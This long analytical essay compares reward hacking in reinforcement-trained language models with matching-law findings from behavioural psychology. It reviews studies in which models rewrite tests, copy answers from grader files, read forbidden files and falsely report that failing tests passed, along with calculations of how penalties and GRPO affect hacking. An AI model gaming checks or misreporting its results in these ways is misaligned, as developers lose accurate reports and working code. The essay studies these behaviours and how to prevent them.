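Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, distinguish the matching law from probability matching, in which each option's share of choices is proportional to its average reward per choice. Under probability matching, hacks would make up 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or 61 percent, of the model's attempts. Ordinary policy gradients don't produce this split. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the probability of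 its outcome, which leads to behavior in proportion to reward. This would prevent the model from hacking exclusively, but it would still hack on 61 percent of its attempts.

Some learning rules do produce matching when an option's payoff depends on earlier choices, as it does on variable-interval schedules. In *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity*, Loewenstein and Seung (2006) proved that matching generally results when connections between brain cells change according to the covariance between reward and neural activity, or how much the two rise and fall together. If the changes instead follow the sum of the covariances between reward and all past activity, the result is maximizing.

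*Matching and maximizing are two ends of a spectrum* (Seung, 2004) shows that a policy gradient method can also produce either matching or maximizing. Its basic rule is the update for z given above, without the baseline. If the learner credits each reward only to its latest choice, it settles where both options yield the same reward per choice, which is matching. If it also credits each reward to a long run of earlier choices, it approaches maximizing, but its estimates become noisier.

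Sakai and Fukai prove more generally that a learner trying to maximize reward will match if it ignores how its past choices affect the options' current rewards. In one of their examples, option 1 always gives a reward if the previous choice was option 2 and never does if the previous choice was option 1. Option 2 gives a reward 20 percent of the time after option 1 and 40 percent of the time after itself.

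| Pattern of choices | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Matching: option 1 on 75% of choices, at random | 0.25 |
| Best random mixture: option 1 on 25% of choices | 0.45 |
| Strict alternation | 0.60 |

In simulations, a learning method called actor-critic produced matching, while another called Q-learning did not. *The actor-critic learning is behind the matching law* (2008) reports that actor-critic learning chooses the richer option on variable-ratio schedules and matches on variable-interval ones. So whether a learner matches or chooses one option exclusively depends on both the learning rule and the schedule.

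A language model could therefore match if hacking earned less reward as it became more common. Suppose that human reviewers notice hacks more easily when they see many of them, so H is 0.95 − 0.7p, while C stays at 0.60. The push toward hacking disappears when p is 0.5, because both responses then earn 0.60. The model would earn a higher average reward of about 0.64 if it hacked only a quarter of the time. But the update credits each attempt only with its own reward, so training would not lead to that mixture.

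With a KL penalty, a model can also use both responses when their payoffs are fixed. The equation for the best policy looks rather like Baum's generalized matching equation written in logarithms, with the original log-odds acting as a bias and 1/β acting somewhat like sensitivity. But the trained model's log-odds depend on the difference between the two rewards, whereas matching depends on their ratio. Dividing both rewards by ten would leave the matching prediction unchanged but would divide the model's incentive to hack by ten.

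### How large a penalty has to be

Developers can try to remove the advantage of hacking by penalizing the hacks they detect. Suppose that a hack passes the test 95 percent of the time and that a monitor detects 80 percent of hacks. If a detected hack keeps any reward it earned from the test but loses a penalty L, its average reward is 0.95 − 0.8L. For honest attempts to gain ground, this has to be less than C:

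L > (0.95 − C)/0.8

The last column of the table assumes that the monitor also wrongly flags 10 percent of honest attempts, which replaces the 0.8 with 0.7.

| Honest attempts that pass | Penalty must exceed | With false alarms, it must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| None | 1.19 | 1.36 |

When no honest attempt passes, the penalty has to cancel the hack's entire average reward of 0.95. Because a fifth of hacks go unpenalized, the penalty for each detected hack must be larger than the reward for a pass.

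Simply giving detected hacks a score of zero would be weaker. If the monitor detects passing and failing hacks equally often, 19 percent of hacks would still pass undetected and earn 1, so hacks would earn 0.19 on average. That is much less than honest attempts earn on average when 60 percent of them pass, but nearly four times what they earn when 5 percent pass.

Suppose the model can also report that it failed, for a reward of 0.1. Hacking then has to earn less than an honest attempt or a report, whichever of the two earns more, so the penalty must exceed 1.06 whether 5 percent or none of the honest attempts pass. But in both cases, a report also earns more than an honest attempt.

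Penalties have worked in practice when detection was good. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *HACKTRACE* that strong penalties cut cheating from 82–91 percent of passing solutions to 1–5 percent.

### Eight attempts at one problem

GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same problem and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean)/group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group of eight contains one hack that passes and seven honest attempts that fail. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the hack's advantage is 0.875/0.33, or about 2.65. Each honest failure gets about −0.38.

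| Honest passes among the other seven | Advantage of the passing hack | Advantage of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 7 | 0 | |

If all seven honest attempts pass, they get the same reward as the hack. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows that when every attempt in a group has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update. The hack is then neither reinforced nor discouraged, so honest success on easy problems can't weaken hacking by itself.

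Training strengthens hacking most on hard problems. If each of the seven honest attempts has a 60 percent chance of passing, a passing hack gets an average advantage of about 0.75, compared with about 2.35 if each has a 5 percent chance. An honest attempt that passes when the other seven fail gets 2.65, the same as a hack would in that position, so real solutions to hard problems can also become more common if the model sometimes finds them.

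Dividing by the standard deviation can also make the size of a penalty irrelevant. Che and colleagues show that when only one attempt in a group has a reward other than zero, its advantage depends only on whether that reward is positive or negative. Suppose one hack passes, seven honest attempts fail, and the monitor detects the hack. A penalty of 0.5 reduces the hack's reward to 0.5, but its advantage is still 2.65, the same as with no penalty. With a penalty of either 2 or 10, its advantage is −2.65.

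This matters most when the monitor misses many hacks. If it detects only 40 percent of them and honest attempts never pass, a basic policy gradient method would need a penalty of about 2.4 to discourage hacking. With GRPO, no penalty is large enough while hacks are so rare that a group almost never contains two. Assuming that passing doesn't affect detection, 57 percent of hacks pass unnoticed and get an advantage of 2.65, while at most 40 percent get −2.65, so hacking becomes more common.

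Once groups often contain several hacks, the size of the penalty matters again, and a large penalty pushes hacking back down. Che and colleagues found that these opposing effects can hold a response at roughly one attempt per group, so its rate depends on group size. In this example, hacking might settle around one attempt in eight. Making a large penalty even larger might change little, and better detection would help more.

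### What happens to effort and delay

The update for z includes no measure of effort. If an honest repair takes 20 steps and a hack takes two, and both always pass, they earn the same reward, so neither becomes more likely relative to the other.

Effort can still matter if it lowers the chance of success. Suppose that each step of a repair goes right 97.5 percent of the time and one mistake ruins the program. A 20-step repair then passes about 60 percent of the time and a 120-step repair about 5 percent. The longer repair is rewarded less often because it fails more often, whereas Horner and Day's participant stayed aggressive even though his long signed sentence worked.

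Developers can also penalize length. If they subtract 0.01 from the reward for every step, the 20-step repair loses 0.20 and the two-step hack loses 0.02. A ten-step limit would be harsher, because the 20-step repair could never pass. Both measures save computing time, but they make hacking relatively more attractive whenever hacks are shorter than repairs.

A slow response also leaves a child less time for other responses. Maya can hit her father several times while she struggles through one long request. Training typically samples a set number of attempts at each problem, so a long attempt doesn't reduce how many others the model makes.

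Delay has even less direct effect. In GRPO the reward depends on the finished attempt, so Rad and colleagues treat the whole attempt as a single decision. A pass after 20 steps counts as much as a pass after two. Some other methods discount later rewards. With a discount of 1 percent per step, a reward keeps 98 percent of its value after two steps and 82 percent after 20. This discount removes the same proportion at every step, unlike the hyperbolic curves fitted to animals.

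A long attempt also makes it harder to work out which steps earned the reward (credit assignment). If the method applies one score to the whole attempt, it reinforces useless steps along with useful ones. If it credits only recent steps, as in Seung's short-horizon case, the early step that found the fault gets no credit. A short hack has few steps, so training may more reliably reinforce the useful ones.

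Credit can also go to the wrong response. If the model spends 15 steps attempting an honest repair and then edits the test, a single score reinforces both the failed attempt and the edit. Herrnstein's changeover delay prevented a similar problem with pigeons.

The other features are simpler to translate. Rate becomes the chance that an attempt earns the reward, and amount becomes the size of the reward. Quality is not separate from amount, because a better reward is just a larger number. Rufus cared about which item he got but not how long he kept it, and a model trained on reward could not show that pattern.

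### Where the comparison fails

The two-response equation treats each problem separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one problem can change its behavior on another. Che and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, a penalty for a wrong one and zero for declining. Within ten training steps, its typical probability of answering questions it knew fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01. When the researchers forced it to answer those questions, it still got at least 94 percent of them right. When they removed the effect of rewards from the questions it usually got wrong, its typical probability of answering the ones it knew stayed near 1.

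Giving a model the option of reporting failure carries this risk, because rewarding reports on impossible problems could teach it to give up on problems it can solve. A larger model in the same study recovered, but only after more than 6,000 steps, and Che and colleagues ran that experiment once. They recommend having the model always answer and state its confidence during training, and deciding afterward which answers to withhold. Hacking learned on hard problems could similarly spread to easy ones, where it has no advantage.

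Training also differs in that it compares each attempt's reward with a baseline. If all eight attempts in a group pass, a pass has no effect, whereas a break can still reinforce Leo's request on a day when every request works. Breaks can also become less reinforcing once Leo has had enough of them, but reward doesn't lose its effect on a model in this way.

The equation also fails to predict the resurgence of problem behavior that often follows when a child's requests stop working. When neither of the model's responses earns anything, H − C is zero and the model's average behavior should stay the same. A developer who saw hacking return under those conditions should look for another cause, such as a change in the problems.

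A model can also respond to instructions before receiving any reward, so a sentence in the prompt that forbids editing the test may lower p immediately. In this respect, the model is more like the adults in Horne and Lowe's experiments, whose choices tended to follow the rules they stated, than like a pigeon or a child with little language.

A model also usually stops learning when training ends. If a substitute teacher gives in to biting next month, Leo can learn from that. But if developers no longer update a model's parameters, a hack that starts or stops working after release won't change them. The model may still adjust to what it reads within a conversation, but a hacking habit from training can persist long after hacking stops being rewarded.

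## Whether models cheat more when honest work is harder

In the expected-reward calculation, hard problems favor hacking because honest attempts at them fail more often, not because they take more work. Human writing and many kinds of training might still leave finished models inclined to take a shortcut when the honest route is long. Researchers can test this by making the honest work harder and leaving the available hacks unchanged.

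### Harder tasks with the same exploits

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) did this with 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model had a command line, Python and 15 minutes per task. The tasks came from four kinds of work, such as cleaning data and searching server logs. One task was to find the ID codes of certain requests in a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly took about eight tool calls (commands the model sends to the computer). In one run, OpenAI's o3 instead used two calls to find an answer file meant for the grader and copy the codes from it.

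Every task had a standard and a hard version. The hard version had two to ten times as much data, more decoys, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks, but the ways to cheat were the same. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard version and 23 on the hard version. The exploit rate, or the percentage of runs in which the model took a shortcut, was higher on the hard version for all 13 models. The table shows seven of them.

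| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are not statistically significant on their own, and each probably reflects only a few runs. The fact that cheating rose in all 13 models is much stronger evidence. If difficulty made no difference and each model's cheating rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 rates would rise about once in 8,000 experiments. The models did similar tasks, so their results aren't fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

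Difficulty affected cheating less than the choice of model did. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but R1-Zero was then trained with reinforcement learning and V3 mainly by imitating examples. R1-Zero cheated more on standard tasks than V3 did on hard ones. None of the models received reward during the tests, so the results reflect habits from earlier training and can't show whether harder problems would make a hack spread during training.

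Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits when honest solutions become complex enough relative to the shortcuts. The results fit this, but the hard versions changed more than the amount of work. A tighter time limit puts pressure on the model, and extra hidden checks lower its chance of passing. Horner and Day's experiment on effort had a similar problem, because the longer signed request also delayed the break.

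The models' written reasoning doesn't establish whether they cheat more when honest work is harder. In one typical passage, a model noted that checking the grader's folder would be more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of logs, which suggests that effort mattered. In another, a model cited time constraints before inventing its results, which suggests time pressure. Written reasoning also doesn't always reflect what led to an action.

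Thaman also linked tasks into chains of two to seven steps. Exploit rates rose moderately up to four steps and sharply at five, then leveled off or fell slightly. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the model has no access to, so the model can't verify its answer. If the amount of work were the main cause, exploit rates should have kept rising at six and seven steps. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the exact pattern is unclear, but the results suggest that uncertainty about success matters as well as effort.

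### Closing off the exploits

Developers can also leave the honest work as it is and harden the environment, making its exploits difficult or impossible to use. Thaman tried four ways of doing this, first separately and then together.

| Change to the environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomize file names or add codes that later steps must carry forward | 5.2% |
| Verify that the model carried out each step | 4.4% |
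| Remove files the task doesn't require | 4.1% |
| Run the grader out of the model's reach and reject badly formed answers | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The models completed 83.2 percent of tasks correctly before hardening and 82.8 percent afterward, a difference that was not significant. If every exploit that hardening prevented had been necessary for a correct answer, the success rate would have fallen by 5.7 percentage points. It fell by 0.4 points, so the models either did most of that work honestly or had not been getting correct answers from the exploits.

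This is good evidence for hardening but weaker evidence about effort, because removing the grader's files makes one exploit impossible rather than harder. That is more like taking Dennis's shampoo out of the building than moving it across the room. Hardening also stops only the exploits that developers have thought of, and Thaman expects it to become less effective as models find subtler ones. It still has an advantage over penalties in training, which work only when a monitor catches the hack.

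### Harder games and better-hidden answers

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied the difficulty of both honest play and hacking. They gave models text versions of familiar games and a set of files to explore. One file contained the solution, and another showed a bug in the game's code. In Wordle, for example, the bug completed any guess that was too short with letters from the secret word. Software recorded when a model opened the solution or used the bug, so no person or other model had to judge what counted as a hack.

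| Game | What made it harder | The five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Fewer guesses | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | More disks to move | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 15-Puzzle | More random moves to shuffle the tiles | 5, 15, 25, 35, 50 |

Five models played each game ten times at each level, for 750 games. Hacking rose steadily with difficulty in most models and games.

The games became harder in different ways. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi takes seven moves with three disks and 127 with seven, so the harder game requires far more work. A Wordle player with two guesses has less work to do than one with six but is less likely to win. A lower chance of success can explain the increase in hacking in Wordle, but effort can't easily explain it. Opening files also didn't count as a turn, so the model could hack without using up any of its few guesses. Even the Tower of Hanoi result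 doesn't isolate effort, because a longer solution gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

Roth and colleagues then kept Wordle the same and made the solution file harder to reach. At level 0, the instructions gave its location. At level 1, the model had to list the files in its starting folder. Levels 2 and 3 put the file one and two folders deeper, level 4 added more decoys, and level 5 encrypted the file and put the key in another folder. Each of five models had 30 runs per level. Three hacked less as the file became harder to reach. The other two, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, hacked in every run at level 0 and in none at the higher levels.

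Listing a folder takes one command, so effort is a poor explanation for the fall from 100 percent to zero. Qwen and Kimi more likely never found the file. The other three models may also have missed it in some runs, in which case those runs don't show the models declining to use it. A better test of effort would tell every model where the file is and vary how much work it takes to decode. Khalifa and colleagues also found less hacking on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier one, which they attribute to the hacks being harder to carry out.

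In another experiment, three models each played 20 runs of ten Wordle games and could remember the earlier games in a run. The first hack often came only after several games, but a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues call this "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that later hacks take less effort because the model has already found the file. The models' parameters didn't change between games, so this was learning within a conversation. Some runs may also have been more prone to hacking from the start.

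Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity. Curiosity could plausibly explain a single hack, since the instructions offered access to the files and didn't forbid reading them. It is a less convincing explanation when a model returns to the solution in game after game.

### Shortcuts that score better than honest work

A model may also choose a shortcut because it earns a higher score, even when honest work is possible. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents (models that can carry out tasks with tools) to build programs that predict values in tables of data. The agents could see their score on a public test and had to make it as good as possible. The researchers then scored the programs on a hidden test where the planted shortcuts didn't work.

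In the first task, rows from the same source, such as one customer, appeared in both the training data and the public test, so a program could do well by looking up the source's average instead of finding a general pattern. In the second task, a program could copy answers from nearly identical training rows. In the third, the answers were random, so honest work could do no better than guessing.

Two AI judges classified 57.1 percent of the runs as reward hacking on average. The rates were 82.5 percent for the shared-sources task, 72.5 percent for near-duplicates and 16.3 percent for random answers. In the first two tasks, part of each answer was impossible to predict from the general pattern, so honest work couldn't match the shortcut's public score. The agents may have chosen the shortcut as much because it scored higher as because it was easier.

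The low hacking rate in the third task doesn't fit well with the idea that hopeless work leads to hacking. But the shortcut there was less convenient, because an agent had to fit its program to the particular test answers, which the instructions forbade. The judges also didn't count reading those answers as hacking if the final program didn't use them. The result suggests that difficult honest work leads to much less hacking when there is no easy shortcut that seems permissible.

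Larger files were one of the things that made honest work harder in Thaman's benchmark, but in Prasad and colleagues' tasks, models hacked less when there was more data. The hacking rate fell from 70.7 percent with 100 rows to 47.9 percent with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues think this is because more data makes the real pattern easier to find. The rate didn't fall in the shared-source task, perhaps because looking up an average was still the easiest way to get a high score.

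Warning the agents against such shortcuts, as the instructions did in half the runs, reduced hacking only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1 to 59.4 percent. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment didn't help either.

Some of these runs may not count as cheating. Averaging earlier results from the same customer is an ordinary technique, and an agent told only to improve its score could reasonably use it. That defense is weaker when the instructions forbid the technique. Prasad and colleagues also found that six of the seven agents showed some awareness of the problem in at least 88 percent of their clearest hacking runs.

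Instructions worked somewhat better in Roth and colleagues' games. All five models hacked less when the prompt forbade it, though none stopped completely. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under greater pressure. So threats in a prompt don't seem to have the same effect as a harder game.

### How much reasoning an exploit needs

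Tool calls measure only part of the work, because a model may also reason at length before it acts. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, developed TRACE, a method for measuring how much of that reasoning the model needs. They cut off its written reasoning at several points, made it answer at each one, and recorded how often the answer earned the reward. A model using a leaked answer can often earn the reward near the beginning of its reasoning, while one solving the problem usually needs most of its reasoning first.

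In one experiment, the correct answer to each math problem appeared in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. A model that learned to copy it could earn the reward after only a small part of its reasoning. It still wrote out a plausible solution, and the length of its reasoning didn't reveal the hack. Counting words would therefore have greatly overstated the work the hack required.

Wang and colleagues also made the leaked answer harder to use. For example, the prompt might give 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. They trained a model with the answer given directly or hidden behind one, two or three steps of calculation. The model took longer to learn the hack when there were more steps, but it eventually earned nearly the full reward in every condition. This fits the policy gradient calculation, in which effort can delay the discovery of a hack but doesn't reduce its reward once the model can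 carry it out. Making a hack harder but still possible may therefore protect only short training runs.

The experiments used small models, and the researchers planted the loopholes. TRACE can also mistake honest work for hacking when a model keeps reasoning about an easy problem after it could already answer. Still, the method supports the premise that exploits often need less reasoning than the tasks they replace.

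### Repeated failure as a rival explanation

Hard tasks also make a model fail repeatedly, and the failures may lead to hacking even if the amount of work doesn't. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for signs of this inside three models. They had the models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, going well or badly. None of the stories involved hacking. They used the average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of story to measure what they call task badness. This measure rose when a message reported more failed attempts, up to about ten, but not when the message reported that a test had taken more seconds.

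The researchers then gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Task badness rose over the ten turns before the model first edited a test, then fell nearly to the level seen on solvable tasks. In runs without cheating, task badness barely changed.

This could just mean that failure and cheating tend to occur together, so the researchers also changed the model's internal activity directly. They subtracted the activity associated with task badness or, for comparison, with other ideas and emotions.

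| What the researchers subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Hard work that is making progress | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

Subtracting hard but successful work reduced cheating only slightly more than subtracting nostalgia, which is unrelated to the task. This is some evidence that failure matters more than difficulty alone. With task badness reduced, the model still wrote that the tests were impossible to pass, but it tried honest repairs for longer. Doubling the change eliminated cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed.

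Relative reinforcement can explain part of this. Each failed repair is an honest response that goes unrewarded, much like a request that an adult ignores. But a low chance of honest success can't explain all of it, because the model recognized that the task was impossible both when it cheated in 39 percent of runs and when it cheated in 97 percent.

The evidence is much less consistent outside Qwen. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated. In Gemma-4-31B, changing task badness affected cheating on the programming task but not on a business task where the model could copy a competitor's work. Even in Qwen, 73 percent of the runs without cheating reached the level at which other runs cheated. The researchers' changes to task badness were also about ten times as large as its natural rise before a hack. Accumulating failure may therefore contribute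 to hacking in some models, but these experiments don't establish it as a general cause.

### The newest models

Newer models still cheat, but there is little direct evidence on how difficulty affects their cheating. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current agents on challenging tasks in ten categories, with an opportunity to cheat in each. Overall cheating scores ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 percent, GPT-6 Astra 47 percent and GPT-6 Sol 72 percent. The researchers didn't vary task difficulty and list it as a factor for future work.

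Differences between categories weakly suggest that agents cheat more when they have a poor chance of succeeding honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62 percent of its attempts to prove unsolved mathematical conjectures and in no more than 20 percent of its attempts in any other category. The nine agents cheated at an average rate of 83 percent on the conjectures, compared with 43 percent in chess and Go games that they started from a favorable position. But the categories also offered different ways to cheat, some of which may have been easier to find or justify.

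One run by an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, resembles Qwen's pattern of repeated failure. The model had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its ability. After seven rejected designs, it looked for a colleague's work, wrote that it shouldn't read or copy the work, and opened the file with its next command.

Researchers could separate the effect of effort from that of failure by giving these models two kinds of task that they complete equally often without cheating, one of which takes several times as many steps. Both kinds would need to contain the same exploit, and the models would need to know where it was and have enough time for either task. If the models cheated more on the longer task, that would be much better evidence that effort itself matters.

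## Training runs in which honest work and hacking both pay

According to the expected-reward calculation, training should favor honest completion only where it earns more proxy reward than hacking. Several teams have trained models on tasks where both honest work and a loophole earn reward, and some of their results fit this prediction while others contradict it.

### Which models find the hack

Khalifa and colleagues built such a task from the number game Countdown. The model has to reach a target using each of a few given numbers once. It also gets the test that will check its answer, and it returns edited versions of both files. In one puzzle, the target was 57 and the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10. One trained model rewrote the test so that any answer passed. Another changed the target to 175, which it could reach with 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. Training rewarded any answer that passed the returned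 test, and the researchers separately checked each answer against the original puzzle to get the true reward.

Rewriting the test always works, and no model solves every puzzle, so hacking should eventually displace honest solutions in any model that tries it. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. The other six models got better at the puzzles, probably because they almost never tried the hack.

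Fine-tuning can introduce a model to a hack. Developers often train a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these (fewer than 200) passed because o4-mini cheated, which it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. Models fine-tuned on these solutions hardly hacked at first, but during reinforcement learning, hacking by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80 to 90 percent of attempts.

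Hacking stayed below 20 percent in two other models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and Llama-3.1-8B barely hacked at all. Bad luck in sampling is unlikely to explain so little hacking. Training used about 4,000 puzzles with eight attempts at each, so a model that hacked at the same rate as its examples would have produced nearly 400 rewarded hacks in one pass. Llama-3.1-8B probably picked up the hack much less readily than the Qwen models did, but the study doesn't establish why.

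The share of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned small models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were cheating examples. Llama-3.2-3B now reached a hacking rate of about 80 percent in all three conditions, even though the 5 percent condition had only 100 cheating examples, fewer than before. Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19 percent in that condition and roughly 45 to 52 percent in the other two.

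### Whether hacking displaces honest solving

As hacking spread, true reward stopped rising in the two models that had found the hack on their own and fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that hacking competes with honest solving and displaces it.

Part of that fall occurs because the model hacks puzzles instead of solving them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking as many as 96 percent of puzzles, so it could solve at most 4 percent, even if it was still able to solve more. Allan's schoolwork similarly almost disappeared when a card earned his breaks, although he could still do it. Researchers have to remove the loophole to find out whether a model has also lost the ability to solve the puzzles.

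Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on the same puzzles and then tested it on a version with no test to edit. After ordinary training, it solved far fewer of these puzzles than it had at the start. However, two of the three runs had collapsed, so the average may not describe a typical run. In another experiment, only half of the training puzzles rewarded hacking. The model then did about as well on the version without a loophole as it did after training with any of the methods meant to prevent hacking. Continued practice at honest solving therefore seems to protect the ability to solve puzzles honestly.

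Hacking can also spread to tasks that the calculation would treat separately. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of their models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems not used in the training. Before any training, cheating accounted for 3 to 4 percent of the two Qwen2.5 models' solutions that passed the visible tests. Afterward, it accounted for 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 41 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 3 to 17 percent during reinforcement learning. The models had learned to rewrite the test on the Countdown puzzles, but on HumanEval they usually cheated by writing programs that returned the answers in the visible tests. An AI judge decided which solutions counted as cheating, and its agreement with human raters was moderate to substantial.

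### How soon hacking takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) looked at timing. They collected 325 training runs with two sizes of Qwen3 model, mostly on 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests would evaluate its program but never showed it the function, so the model could write its own. A program earned the same reward whether it passed the real tests or only the model's own. Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda had used a similar loophole in 2025 to compare ways of preventing hacking.

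Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first training step in which at least half of the attempts involved hacking. Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach this point sooner. A simple reading of the policy gradient equation predicts that a hack that starts out ten times as common spreads much faster, but this assumes that the advantage of hacking and the speed of learning are the same in both runs, and they differed.

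Hacking took over sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem. With more attempts, a rare hack is more likely to turn up and earn a reward. GRPO may add to this effect. Suppose hacks are rare and every honest attempt fails. A lone hack gets an advantage of about 3.9 in a group of 16 attempts and 7.9 in a group of 64. Each attempt counts for a quarter as much in the larger group, but the group is about four times as likely to contain a hack, so the overall push toward hacking on that problem about doubles.

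Hacking also took over earlier when training started with easy problems, a common choice among developers, than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this happens because the hard problems come late in training, when few honest solutions are available to compete with hacks. The group calculation partly supports this, since a hack gains most when honest attempts fail. But it also implies that the easy problems should hold hacking back at first, so it doesn't clearly predict which order is worse. The way onset is measured may also contribute, because it depends only on the problems in the current step. A step full of hard problems can cross the halfway mark even if the model would hack less often on a typical mixture.

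To find better orders without running each one, Deng and colleagues built a simulator from ten runs of the smaller model. Its predictions of the median onset of hacking were off by an average of 11.3 percent across eight training plans for the larger model. The error was zero on one plan with a lower learning rate, probably because hacking never took over and the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. They then used the simulator to choose four new orders. In real training, hacking began an average of 96.6 percent later with these orders than with four ordinary ones. The model also solved 4.7 percent more problems honestly before onset.

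The problems and rewards were the same in every order, so no order removed the advantage of hacking. The orders gave developers more time to train before hacking took over. The expected-reward condition is more useful for predicting which response will grow than how fast it will grow.

Deng and colleagues also counted an attempt as a hack if the program worked but came with a rigged test. Such an attempt combines honest work with hacking, so the two are not alternatives. A model can try to solve the problem and add a rigged test in case its solution fails, which raises its chance of reward with little extra effort. Honest work alone can't earn more reward than this combination unless the rigged test is penalized.

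### Penalties, prompts and filtered examples

Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model most prone to hacking in their study. One was inoculation prompting, in which developers describe the loophole in the training prompt and invite the model to exploit it, then leave the invitation out when they use the model.

| Remedy | Hacking | True reward |
|---|---|---|
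| Take 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a hack | Below 20% | Recovered and kept rising |
| Mildly worded ban on editing the test | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Strictly worded ban | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Near 100% with the invitation, almost none without it | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Remove cheating examples before fine-tuning | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |

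The strict ban would look like a success if we measured only the hacking rate. Rufus and Sabrina similarly had little or no problem behavior in one treatment phase, but they also stopped asking for anything. The expected-reward condition can't explain the collapse under the ban, because the ban didn't change the rewards.

The penalties test the condition more directly. The researchers could detect every hack by checking whether the model's edits to either file had changed the puzzle or the test. But even the largest penalty left a hack worth 0.25, more than an honest failure earned, so whether a penalty discourages hacking depends on how often honest attempts pass. The table applies the GRPO formula to eight attempts, one of which is a hack.

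| Penalty | What the hack earns | Honest passes needed among the other seven to weaken hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 |

The smallest penalty should work only if the model solves more than three quarters of the puzzles, yet this penalty also held the hacking rate below 20 percent. One likely reason is that hacking was rare at the start of reinforcement learning, so the model had time to get better at the puzzles. It could pass the three-quarters mark, since it solved 78 percent after training on filtered examples. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more effectively, as the condition predicts. They also reduced cheating on other tasks, and on HumanEval the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38 to 15 percent.

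Removing the cheating examples worked because the model then almost never tried a hack, even though one would still have earned full reward. This remedy would not protect a model that discovers the hack for itself, as two of the eight did. Developers also have to check, though only once, whether every example really solves its puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering where such a check is feasible and penalties where it isn't.

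With inoculation prompting, hacking had the advantage throughout training and took over, as the condition predicts. It then largely disappeared once the prompt no longer invited it. This resembles the behavior of the boys in Nevin and colleagues' study who asked mostly after a timer sounded. In both cases, a signal had come to control when the response occurred. The reward calculation leaves out such signals, so it can't predict what a model will do when the signal is gone.

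### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

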